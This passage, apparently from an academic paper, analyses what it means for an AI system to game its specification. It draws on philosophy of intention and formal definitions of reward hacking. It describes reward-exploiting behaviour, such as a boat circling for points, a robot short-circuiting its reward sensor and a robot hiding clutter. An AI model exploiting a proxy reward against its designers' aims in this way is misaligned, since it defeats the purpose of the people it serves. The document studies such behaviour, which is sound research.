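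A waiter fills in the background without noticing, whereas a program that computes a reward contains only what somebody wrote into it. So the flip did earn the reward, but the waiter with the concrete did not carry out the order. This difference matters because accusing a system of gaming implies that it satisfied its specification. Sadovsky's *Intentions and Truth* discusses Amelia, a housekeeper in a children's story who is told to change the towels and alters them instead of putting out fresh ones. Someone who believes in strictly literal meaning will agree with Amelia that she followed her instructions, even if her employer wanted something else. A contextualist, who thinks that words have a definite meaning only in a setting, will say she did not follow them. If the contextualist is right, a language model that interprets a prompt in some absurd sense and acts on it has failed to do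 what the user asked, and has not gamed the prompt. The charge of gaming would then apply mainly where a program checks the result.

A behaviour can break one of the background assumptions Searle describes without going against the designer's intention, because some assumptions are only expectations about how the world works. Krakovna and colleagues trace some cases of gaming to false assumptions of this kind, which they describe as "details that simply never occurred to the designer". For example, a team that trains a program to improve traffic flow might assume that the routing software has no security holes. Move 37 upset an assumption that Go players had held for generations, and AlphaGo's designers were delighted. The customer's assumption about concrete is a requirement as well as an expectation, because he wants to eat the steak.

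Searle extends his claim from sentences to thoughts, and holds that beliefs and intentions also have definite conditions of success only against a background. Recanati disagrees about what this can mean, because a sentence can keep its meaning when a change of background changes what satisfies it, but an order can't remain the same order. He argues that the order to mow the grass and the order to slice it are different orders, even if people give them in the same words, and that the same holds for intentions.

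If Recanati is right, the background helped determine what the designer intended, so it is not something an interpreter may add afterwards. Two researchers on a team could therefore both write "make the robot walk" in their notes and, without realising it, intend different things.

### Two meanings of "unintended"

Write $I(p)$ for "the designer intended that $p$", and let $b$ stand for the statement that the system behaves in a certain way. Someone who calls the behaviour unintended may mean either of two things:

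$$\neg I(b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad I(\neg b)$$

$\neg I(b)$ means that the designer did not intend the behaviour $b$, which is true of everything a system does that nobody planned, including Move 37. A behaviour is contrary to intention when the designer intended it not to happen, written $I(\neg b)$. This can hold even if the designer never thought about $b$. In the dice example, a person who wants a game suitable for small children has already ruled out gambling without having to think of it.

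An intention can allow a behaviour that the designer neither planned nor ruled out. Wittgenstein remarks that tennis has no rules for how high or how hard one throws the ball. An unusually high throw is still clearly allowed, because the game leaves this to the players. Designers who use reinforcement learning similarly leave the method to the agent, so when they say nothing about a method, they have often permitted it. An intention fails to cover a behaviour only when it neither rules the behaviour out nor clearly permits it.

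Definitions of gaming tend not to distinguish these possibilities. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues require a high-scoring action to be "unintended by a model's developers or users", and $\neg I(b)$ is enough to meet that condition. Dharna and colleagues describe solutions that satisfy the letter of a task but do not solve it "as desired". That phrase can be read either way, although their examples of failure mostly call for $I(\neg b)$. In one of their examples, a household robot's reward penalises visible clutter, so the robot might hide things in the wrong cabinets. Its owner wants a clean house with everything in its place, and that goal rules the behaviour out.

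Dharna and colleagues also write of systems that break the "intended constraints" of their training environment and do things developers had thought impossible. These descriptions don't always go together. A developer who believes that an agent cannot climb a wall in a simulated world has no reason to decide whether climbing is acceptable. If she put the wall there to keep the agent in, climbing it defeats her purpose, but if the wall was only scenery, climbing it surprises her without breaking any constraint she intended. When Dharna and colleagues speak elsewhere of an "unarticulated constraint", they assume that a constraint existed and only the wording was missing. That is sometimes true, but the developer's surprise alone is not evidence for it.

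### Levels of description

In most of these examples, a purpose determines what the intention rules out. But one person can have a purpose at several levels of generality, and what is ruled out can depend on the level. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed this problem in "The Forum of Principle" (1981), an essay about how judges should read the United States Constitution. He distinguished a lawmaker's abstract intention, such as the intention to forbid cruel punishments, from the concrete intention, which includes the lawmaker's own opinions about which punishments are cruel.

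The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* illustrates the distinction with a university appointment. You ask a colleague for advice about tenure, and he writes that a candidate should be a first-rate teacher, be active in research and serve the best interest of the university. You also know that he thinks Professor Green should not get tenure. But Green has impressive teaching evaluations and plenty of publications. You could respect your colleague's advice by voting as he would or by applying his criteria to Green's record. He intended both that you should use the criteria and that Green should fail them, so you can't decide how to vote just by following his intentions.

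Dworkin concluded that a judge who appeals to the lawmakers' intention must choose how abstractly to describe it. The lawmakers' states of mind cannot settle that choice, which is a judgement about how to read the law. As The New Republic's *Virtues and Verdicts* reports, he thought that a ban on cruel and unusual punishments could cover whatever is in fact cruel, or only what people considered cruel when it was written. He favoured the first, more abstract reading because he thought it fitted the text best. Whittington, in *Dworkin's "Originalism"*, objects that this account of the founders' intentions is theoretically flawed, but grants that there may be other good reasons for wanting judges to enforce broad principles.

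A designer's intentions, too, can be concrete or abstract. An engineer on the AlphaGo team who was a strong Go player might have been taught that a shoulder hit on the fifth line is a blunder. He would then have objected to Move 37, which was a fifth-line shoulder hit, even though he intended the program to find moves that win. That more abstract intention would clearly take priority over his opinion of the move.

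The intention is harder to identify with CoastRunners, where the researchers might have described their aim as getting the boat round the course, getting it to play the game well, or finding out what a learning algorithm can do. Someone who wants to excuse an exploit can usually find a description abstract enough to fit it, while someone who wants to condemn a surprising solution can insist on every detail of what the designer had pictured.

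The choice of level is less open for a designer than for a court, however. A constitution has many authors, who voted for the same words for different reasons. A single designer often holds a concrete aim because of a more abstract one, and then there is a fact about which aim the designer would give up if the two conflicted. A stack without a grasp would have satisfied Popov's team if they wanted the arm to grasp the brick only as a way to get a stack, but not if they wanted grasping for its own sake, as a skill that real robots need. These are facts about the team's reasons, and an outsider who respects them is not imposing a view. But a designer's reasons may not settle the level, and then whoever picks one is making a judgement of their own, as Dworkin's judge does.

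### Open texture

Settling the level may not be enough, because the words that express the aim can leave it unclear whether a new case is covered. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this problem "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". A concept has open texture if its previous use, however careful, doesn't settle whether it applies to some possible new cases. Ordinary vagueness is different because we can fix it by making a word more precise, as when we choose a minimum height for "tall". Open texture remains after such repairs, because nobody can foresee all the ways in which a new case might be strange.

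In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines that you go to fetch a chair and it disappears. A few moments later you can see it and touch it again, and then it disappears once more. He observes that we have no rules ready for saying whether there was a chair, and that we don't miss them. The word "chair" still has a meaning without such rules. In the same way, a designer's word may settle the ordinary cases even if it fails to settle a bizarre one.

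He also writes that we do not know the boundaries of the concept of a game "because none have been drawn". Whether some borderline activity is a game is therefore indeterminate, not just underdetermined by the evidence. He adds that if somebody else drew a sharp boundary, he could not acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one.

Wittgenstein compares a concept without sharp boundaries to a picture of a red rectangle with blurred edges. Several slightly different rectangles would do equally well as a sharp version of the picture, but a circle would not. This suggests a way to sort behaviours that a designer never considered. The designer's aim can also be sharpened in several ways that fit what the designer wanted and why. If all of these sharper versions exclude a behaviour, it is contrary to intention. If some exclude it and others allow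 it, it is outside intention.

Wittgenstein himself points out a limit to the method. When the colours in the original merge without an outline, a circle or a heart would do as well as a rectangle, and "anything—and nothing—is right". He thought people who look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics are in this position. A designer who asks a model for a beautiful poem may be in the same position.

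### A flip, a slide and a walk on the hands

The flipped brick is a clear case. Popov's team might have cared most about the stack, about the grasp that leads to it, or about skills that a real robot could use. The flip served none of these aims, and "stacked" is not open-textured enough to cover a brick lying upside down on a table. So the flip was contrary to the team's intention whether or not anyone on the team had imagined it, just as gambling was contrary to what the person wanted for the children.

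Krakovna and colleagues give a less straightforward example, from a 2019 video called *AI Learns to Walk*. A simulated humanoid robot was supposed to learn to walk, but it folded its legs beneath it, hooked them together and slid along the ground on its side. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the simulator and say the task rested on incorrect assumptions about the simulated physics.

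Nobody would call sliding on one's side walking, so open texture is not the difficulty here. Whether the slide counts as gaming depends on why the designer wanted the robot to walk. If the designer wanted to see a two-legged gait emerge, walking was itself the goal, and the slide was contrary to the intention. If the designer wanted the robot to get across the ground and mentioned walking only because that is how things with legs usually move, the slide achieved the aim by an unexpected method and was not gaming. If the designer wanted a way of moving that would work on a physical robot, the slide failed because it relied on a flaw that exists only in the simulator, and an upright gait that relied on the same flaw would have failed too.

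The video's title and the task description both suggest that walking itself was the designer's goal. They aren't conclusive, because someone who only wanted the robot to move would probably have called it walking too. But if the designer had one of these aims and not a loose mixture of them, there is a correct answer, and anyone who knew the designer's reasons would know it.

Suppose a hobbyist builds a simulated figure with arms and legs and wants it to learn to walk. Her scoring rule rewards the distance it covers without falling over. She has no real robot in mind and no further use for the result, and she has told a friend that the figure is free to find its own way of walking. After a night of training, it turns upside down and crosses the screen on its hands, with regular alternating steps and good balance.

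Did she intend to exclude a figure that moves on its hands? People say that acrobats walk on their hands, but they also say that a baby can't walk yet, and would still say so if the baby somehow learned to do a handstand. The permission she gave doesn't help, since it covers every way of walking and the question is whether this is one. No doubt she assumed that the figure would use its legs, but she may have assumed it only as Go players assumed things about the fifth line. Her purpose was to see a figure learn to walk, so it also depends on what counts as walking. Suppose, too, that if someone had asked her beforehand, her answer would have depended on how they phrased the question.

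Nothing in this story makes walking on the hands either contrary to her intention or within what she allowed. More evidence about her would not help, because the story already includes everything relevant, so it is neither true nor false that the figure gamed its specification.

The hobbyist's intention still rules out a figure that slides on its side or topples forward to gain a few metres, and it allows a limp or a swagger. Wittgenstein questions whether an enclosure with a hole in it is as good as none, and for most purposes it is better than none. If she now adds a penalty for touching the floor with a hand, she closes one of the holes in her intention. But the figure did not break that rule the night before, because she had not yet made it.

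## What the designer would have said, and what the designer says afterwards

The hobbyist's answer about walking on the hands would have depended on how someone phrased the question. But if someone had asked Popov's team before training whether it would be acceptable for the arm to turn the red brick upside down and leave it on the table, they would have said no however the question was phrased. So an accuser may only need to work out what the designer would have said about the behaviour, without showing that the designer had thought about it.

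### Asking beforehand

The standard version of this idea is in *Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein accepts that when a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, the teacher already knows that 1002 should come after 1000. He takes this to mean roughly that if anyone had asked the teacher then what comes after 1000, he would have replied 1002. Wittgenstein compares it to saying that you would have jumped in if somebody had fallen into the water.

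The same test for designers is that a behaviour is contrary to intention if the designer, asked beforehand, would have rejected it. Her answer may depend on more than the behaviour, however. Let $A(b; q, i, t)$ be the answer she would have given at time $t$ if someone had asked her, in wording $q$ and with information $i$, whether behaviour $b$ was acceptable. Then

$$b \text{ is contrary to intention} \iff A(b; q, i, t) = \text{no}$$

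where $t$ is some time before the system acted. If the answer is yes, the intention allowed the behaviour. People who apply the test have to choose $q$, $i$ and $t$, though they rarely mention it.

The test relies on a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it, and a designer can be disposed to reject a behaviour that nobody ever mentions to her. Dispositionalists think that meaning or intending something consists in having such tendencies. On their view, the designer's tendency to say no is her intention to exclude the behaviour. A more modest view is that the tendency is good evidence of her intention, whatever the intention consists in. Kripke's sceptic raises problems of finitude, error and normativity for dispositionalism, and all three also affect the test's value as evidence.

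### Finitude, error and normativity

The finitude problem is that a person's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. If her meaning consists in her dispositions, nothing settles whether she means plus or a function that differs from plus only for those numbers. Designers have the same problem with very large outputs, because nobody could read a program of a hundred million lines and say whether all of it was acceptable.

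Simon Blackburn replied in 1984 that ordinary dispositions also cover endless cases. A glass would decay long before it reached Alpha Centauri, but it is still disposed to break there, because it would break if the dispositions it has on earth could operate there. Similarly, Jones would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she could keep repeating the procedures she uses for small ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, which is what dispositionalists are trying to explain.

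Boghossian answers that the comparison with the glass fails. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri without any physical change, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes from this that she has the potential to become world champion.

Boghossian seems to be right about arithmetic, but most accusations of gaming don't involve anything so large. An attempt at stacking lasted only seconds, and the team could have judged a description of the flip with their ordinary mental abilities. The hundred-million-line program is different because someone would have to summarise it for the designer, and her answer would depend on the summary.

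The error problem is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Smith always forgets to carry, so he answers 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say he is wrong, but if his dispositions determine what he means by "+", he is giving the right answer for some other function. Designers can also be wrong about what serves their own aims. The imagined AlphaGo engineer would have rejected Move 37, so by the test of what he would have said, the move was contrary to his intention, although it served his aim of winning.

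An obvious repair is to count only answers that people give in good conditions. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 that Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the great majority of normal situations. Normal situations are those in which she is clear-headed, not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she answers more questions.

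The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that a clear-headed Jones could still mean some function like quus and be reliably wrong about it. Warren can rule this out only by defining normal situations as ones in which she means addition, which assumes what he set out to explain. The same difficulty arises with the engineer, who is sober and well rested and would reject Move 37 every time. He doesn't know that the move helps to win, and that knowledge is relevant only because he wants to win. So we have to know something about a designer's intention before we can say what she needs to know for her answer to count.

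This circle is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain intentions entirely in terms of dispositions, but less so for someone who just wants to know whether Move 37 was contrary to the engineer's intention, since we know he wanted to win. Henry Jackman argues that Kripke's objections assume each meaning rests on a single disposition, and that they don't defeat an account based on all of a person's dispositions together. The engineer is disposed to object to the move, but presumably also to withdraw the objection once he sees that it wins.

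The normativity problem is that a disposition concerns only what people would say, whereas what they meant bears on what they *should* say. Likewise, an accusation of gaming implies that the behaviour fell short of what the designer intended, and predicting that the designer would have complained doesn't establish that.

If someone had asked the hobbyist whether the figure might end up walking exactly like her former boss, she would have said no emphatically. But a figure that learned such a walk would not have gamed anything, because she set it the task of learning to walk, and the resemblance is irrelevant to that task. She might also have had no view on the matter until someone asked. Similarly, the fact that a man would have jumped into the water to save someone does not mean he already intended to get wet.

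Hannah Ginsborg's account of meaning suggests a partial remedy. She holds that to mean something, a person must be disposed to respond in a certain way and must also take that response to be appropriate. We could likewise count a designer's "no" only if the designer would give it as a judgement about what the task called for. We would then ask "Is this what you asked for?" instead of "Would you like this?", and the hobbyist would probably have to say yes to the boss's walk.

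### Two fair questions about a spreadsheet

Even this better question has more than one wording. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an invented office task in which a user asks for a Total column on a sheet of quarterly sales and wants the other sheets left unchanged. One system puts a formula in every row, and another pastes in the totals as plain numbers. Both columns show the correct totals, so a grader who checks only for that cannot tell them apart.

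Suppose the user had never thought about formulas, and somebody asked her about the pasted version before the system ran. She would probably say yes to "If the new column shows the right total for every row, as plain numbers, is that what you asked for?" She would probably say no to "If the totals don't change when you correct a monthly figure, is that what you asked for?" Both questions describe the pasted column truthfully and neither is a trick, so the same person would both accept and reject the same behaviour at the same moment.

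The next step is to ask her one question that includes both facts. If she corrects the figures every month, she will reject the pasted numbers, and her earlier yes came from not noticing that they wouldn't update. If she wants to print the sheet that afternoon and file it, she will accept them, and her earlier no was about a defect that would never affect her. Hasanbeig and colleagues say that she plainly cares about totals that update. That is probably true of most people who ask for a Total column, but it is an assumption about her purposes.

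Asking the hobbyist a more detailed question would not settle what she intended. She might say yes if asked whether the figure could find its own way of walking, even on its hands, but no if asked whether a figure that never used its legs had learned to walk. If she heard both descriptions together, her answer might depend on which came last.

We should therefore call a behaviour contrary to intention only if the designer would have rejected it under every fair and reasonably full description. If she would have accepted it under all of them, it was allowed. If her answers would have been mixed, it was outside her intention, or at least the test gives us no reason to say anything stronger. Deciding which descriptions are fair takes judgement, but people can usually recognise an unfair one, such as "the arm repositioned the brick" as a description of the flip.

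A designer's answer also depends on how much she is told. OpenAI's researchers would presumably have been pleased to hear that their boat would outscore human players, but less pleased once they learned how it would do so. More information is better here because it lets the researchers apply the aim they already have. But information can also give people new aims. The hobbyist might watch a beautiful handstand gait and decide she prefers it to walking on legs, in which case her approval would show what she wants now, not what she wanted before.

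A designer's answer also depends on when the designer is asked, even without a change of mind. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, but the researchers weren't told to expect a repeat. Their two ratings of it agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

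Zhang and colleagues conclude that the researchers' standards drifted, but the evidence for a shift in one direction is weak. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and neither that rise nor the change in the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity was statistically significant. Much of the variation may be noise. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the person's view of the idea had changed. A designer could therefore accept a borderline behaviour in March and reject it in April without a change in her aims, so a single answer about such a case is weak evidence of what she wants.

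### Reporting an intention or settling it

In practice, hardly anyone asks designers about a behaviour beforehand. They see it and then say that they didn't mean that. Philosophers call a first-person statement like this an avowal, and Crispin Wright thinks it is puzzling that our avowals of intention are so reliable. We say what we intend without effort and without inferring it from evidence, and other people normally take our word for it. Yet an intention has no distinctive feeling, and whether we have it depends partly on what we say and do in situations we have not yet considered.

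Wright's solution is a "judgement-dependent" account, on which a person's best judgement about what she intends determines what she intends, rather than detecting it. We can set a judgement aside if there is a special reason to distrust it, such as insincerity or self-deception. The account implies that when a designer looks back and sincerely says what she intended, in good conditions, her statement partly fixes what she intended. On the opposing view, she is only reporting an intention that was or wasn't there already, so she can be sincere and still be wrong.

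Suppose Popov's team had watched the arm flick the red brick onto the other one and had sincerely said that this was never what they meant. If nothing in their earlier aims bore on throwing, the reporting view implies that they were mistaken. On Wright's account they could be right, but then the arm would have gamed its specification partly because of what they said afterwards. That is hard to accept, because an accusation of gaming concerns a standard that already applied when the system acted. Wright's account would also need to cover cases where two halves of the team sincerely say opposite things about what they meant.

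Another reason for caution about avowals comes from an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu 2026). Fifty people chose the better of two AI responses, as annotators do when companies collect training data. Four times per person, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labelled it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps. One participant had chosen a response that used the planet Venus to explain Lucifer's title "morning star". The page then showed the rejected response, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

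Here there was a record of what each person had chosen, and a sincere statement to the contrary didn't alter it. Wright could fairly reply that people are not in good conditions to judge when an experimenter has just misled them. They also had no stake in the texts. In earlier studies that Wu cites, people detected between a third and a half of the swaps when the choices concerned their own moral and political views. A team that has spent months on a robot arm would surely notice if someone replaced its goal. But designers often say what they meant while looking at behaviour that somebody has just called cheating, and Wu also cites work in which small changes in wording or display altered annotators' preferences.

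The reporting view seems better for accusations of gaming. We can still give a designer's word a good deal of weight, since she usually knows more about her aims than anyone else, but we can also check it against what she wrote, said and did before.

### Criteria drift

Looking at outputs can change a designer's criteria as well as her account of them. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for the output of language models. Nine people who had built products with such models were asked to check how well a model picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets. The model's instructions were to extract up to three names from each tweet and not to extract hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria, mark outputs as good or bad, and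 look at the checks EvalGen produced, thinking aloud as they worked.

The nine participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For example, two of them at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

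Participants disagreed about hashtags. When a tweet contained "#Nike", the model sometimes returned "Nike" without the symbol. One participant wanted Nike left out, while another wanted it included as long as the symbol was gone. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked only for the "#" character and so suited only the second participant. A third wasn't sure what the rule should be and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

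Shankar and colleagues infer that nobody can completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have helped, because participants were adapting their criteria to what the model happened to produce. This is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people in one short session. The criteria may also have drifted more than they would in a designer's own project, because the researchers had supplied the task. Three participants changed the prompt, but the others were grading outputs for a purpose they had only just been given. They may have had no settled intention about "#Nike" because they had no use for the list of names.

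A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), did include experts. Its participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Each participant read a request, such as one for weight-loss advice, and listed what a good response should contain, then revised the list after reading three responses from language models. The study also put five language models through the same two stages.

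The participants' criteria drifted here too. One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after seeing a response that recommended both. Her criteria for the same request also included a rule against specific diets such as ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so she seems to have been applying an aim she already had. Other additions seem to have come from the responses themselves. The experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting before they read any responses. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 in nutrition and 1.8 in mathematics, and one dietitian required a bulleted list of foods.

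Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is genuine drift or something closer to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data too closely and does badly on other data. They note that experts, lay users and language models all moved towards criteria that described features of the responses they saw. We can't tell which it is from their study, because every participant saw the same three responses to a given request, and nobody revised their criteria without seeing responses. Showing different responses to different groups would test whether the criteria depended on the sample. Giving another group fifteen more minutes to think, without any responses, would show how much of the change was due to reflection.

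Designers of evaluation tools have mostly accepted the finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool that derives criteria from outputs because people discover their criteria by working with outputs. But criteria derived this way are not always better. Hasanbeig and colleagues built a system that rewrites grading criteria after comparing several models' attempts at a task. AI reviewers audited 19 of these rewrites and found that 11 improved the criteria, 4 were neutral and 4 made the criteria worse. In some of the bad cases, the new criteria accepted a mistake that all the models had made.

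Drift can therefore weaken an accusation against the system as well as support one. The dietitian's new rule excluded a response that her written list might have allowed, while the two people who relaxed the proper-noun rule passed outputs they had been failing a few minutes earlier.

### Clarification and revision

If designers' criteria can change once they see the result, an accuser can always claim that the behaviour was unintended. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes this objection to charges of misalignment in general. "Intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed, so it is easy to reconstruct afterwards. He argues that unless we fix the intention independently of the outcome, we can describe almost any harmful consequence as unintended. He wants us to judge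 systems the way courts judge people in negligence cases, by what was knowable when they acted.

Großmann imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system would have done well. If Transformers later caused great harm, someone who judged only by consequences would have to call the system misaligned. The counterfactual test has the same defect if it gives the designers information they didn't have at the time. They would have refused the invention if they had known about the later harm, but that doesn't show that the system went against anything they intended in 2000.

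The objection works against accusers who infer the intention from the bad outcome. It doesn't show that a designer must have stated her intention in advance, or that whatever she says later is suspect. In Wittgenstein's example, someone says "I didn't mean that sort of game" only after the children have started gambling, and he is right. He is explaining an intention he already had. Großmann asks for an intention fixed beforehand, and it can be fixed before anyone puts the relevant part of it into words.

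We need a way to tell clarification from revision. A later verdict clarifies an intention if it follows from the aims and reasons the designer already had, together with facts she has since learned about the behaviour. It revises the intention if she has to add, drop or re-rank an aim to reach it. Only a clarification can support the charge that the system gamed its specification, because only it describes a standard that applied when the system acted.

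Suppose the spreadsheet user opens the file, finds pasted numbers and says she meant formulas. If she has corrected the figures every month for two years, this is a clarification. If she had planned to print and file the sheet, but then saw a colleague's version with formulas and preferred it, this is a revision, even if she sincerely believes she wanted formulas all along. The change to the proper-noun rule also looks like a revision, since the participants had already failed outputs they now wanted to pass. The hashtag rule is harder to classify because participants may have had different reasons for it. Someone who wanted hashtags removed because the symbols look untidy already had a reason to accept "Nike", while someone with no particular reason for the rule had to make a new decision.

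Someone's reasons are often hard to know. One check is to apply the designer's new criterion to results she accepted earlier. If several of them fail it, she has probably changed her standard. Another is to ask whether she would have made the same complaint about a result she liked. For example, a benchmark author who objects to a trick only when a rival's model uses it is not clarifying what the benchmark was for.

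A more demanding check would remove the influence of hindsight. An investigator would give the designer's notes from before the run to colleagues who know the project but haven't heard what the system did. The investigator would then describe a dozen possible behaviours, including the disputed one, and ask which of them the task ruled out. Varying the wording between colleagues and asking again a few weeks later would show how much of any disagreement is noise. If nearly all of them reject the disputed behaviour, the designer's complaint very likely expresses an intention she already had. If they are divided, the notes may leave out a reason that she never wrote down, so she should have the chance to state it and to point to something she did at the time because of it.

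## Formal definitions that assume a true reward

Deciding whether a designer is clarifying an intention or revising it can take a lot of investigation. Researchers who study reward hacking mathematically avoid this problem by starting with two reward functions: the proxy reward used in training and a true reward that they assume captures what the designer wants. Given both, anyone can calculate whether pursuing the proxy does damage as measured by the true reward. But the calculation can't show that the designer has a true reward, or which function it is.

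### Two rewards that disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They fix an environment, meaning its states, the available actions and the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and leave the reward open. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average discounted total that a policy $\pi$ collects under the reward function $R_i$. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

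$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and improving a policy by one of them can never make it worse by the other.

Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A reward that gives every policy the same value is trivial, and it can't disagree with anything. Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order are equivalent, and they can't disagree with each other. Skalse and colleagues prove that if we allow all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random with any probabilities, these are the only unhackable pairs. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant kind.)

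The proof depends on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum. Let $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Then

$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F^{\pi}(s,a)\, R_i(s,a)$$

Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and policies with equal value under $R_1$ lie on a flat surface in that space, as do policies with equal value under $R_2$. Consider a policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the two surfaces through its point tilt differently, they divide the nearby points into four wedges, and in one of them $J_1$ is higher and $J_2$ is lower than at the original point. Small changes to the action probabilities can move the policy into that wedge, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if the surfaces coincide and both values rise on the same side, in which case the rewards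 rank all policies alike.

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't help, because that set still allows small changes in every direction. But if the set of policies is finite and they don't all behave alike, then for any reward there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it.

The definition treats $R_1$ and $R_2$ the same way, which Skalse and colleagues call counter-intuitive, since they set out to study a proxy and a true reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the score and the goal of finishing the race are hackable because the boat that circled in a lagoon collecting points did well on one and badly on the other. They would be just as hackable if somebody wanted a high score and had used finishing times as the proxy. A boat that sped to the finish and missed most of the targets would then be the one gaming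 the specification. We can show mathematically that the two standards conflict, but we need a fact about OpenAI's researchers to say which of them was the goal.

Hackability also doesn't show that any system has gamed anything. It requires only that some change in behaviour could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never find such a change. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which an agent may be very unlikely to learn. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

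### A corrupted signal

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, had already made the true reward a part of the environment. In their model each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot{R}(s)$, but the agent observes only

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s))$$

where $C$ is a corruption function that can alter the reward differently in each state. For example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, $C$ returns the maximum reward whatever the true reward is.

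This fits the shower well, because the sensor was measuring something until the water got in, but it fits CoastRunners less well. Everitt and colleagues model the lagoon as having zero true reward and high observed reward, but the game's points never measured finishing, so there was no such measurement to distort. They note that $C$ can stand for the difference between two functions, so the model doesn't need a physical fault. In that case the true reward has to come from somewhere else, and they write that it may be the boat's final position or the time it takes, "depending on the designers' intentions".

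The circling boat does terribly under both candidates, so the choice between them doesn't matter to the usual accusation. It would matter for a boat that blocked its rivals and finished first but slowly. The model requires one function or the other, and OpenAI's researchers may never have chosen between them.

Everitt and colleagues also prove that an agent can't recover the true reward from the observed one without further assumptions. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For any true reward and corruption function, define a mirror-image pair:

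$$\dot{R}^{-}(s) = 1 - \dot{R}(s), \qquad C^{-}_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

The two changes cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, although the best behaviour in one is the worst in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible policy, where regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knew which world it was in. The robot's observations are consistent with the shower reward being genuine and the reward for baking cakes being faulty.

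The theorem resembles Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus, since two incompatible standards fit everything the agent observes. But Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function a speaker meant, whereas Everitt and colleagues assume that one of the two worlds is the real one, so their theorem is about underdetermination. They avoid the problem by assuming, for instance, that designers have ensured the reward is correct in certain states, such as when the agent is back in the laboratory.

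### The behaviour a designer had in mind

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, pay more attention to how designers arrive at a proxy. They argue that a designer usually imagines a range of behaviour and writes a reward that captures the objective within that range. They represent this imagined behaviour with a "base policy". Laidlaw suggests in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* that the base policy may be what the designer had in mind when writing the proxy.

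Their definition has two conditions. First, the proxy $\tilde{R}$ must correlate with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde{R})}{\sigma_{\tilde{R}}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_{R}}\right] = r > 0$$

Here $\mu_{\text{base}}$ records how often the base policy visits each combination of state and action, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Second, a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy must do worse than the base policy by the true reward:

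$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

The first condition excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. The second sets a threshold, so that a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. Unlike hackability, the definition isn't symmetric, because the policy must be optimised for one reward and is then judged by the other.

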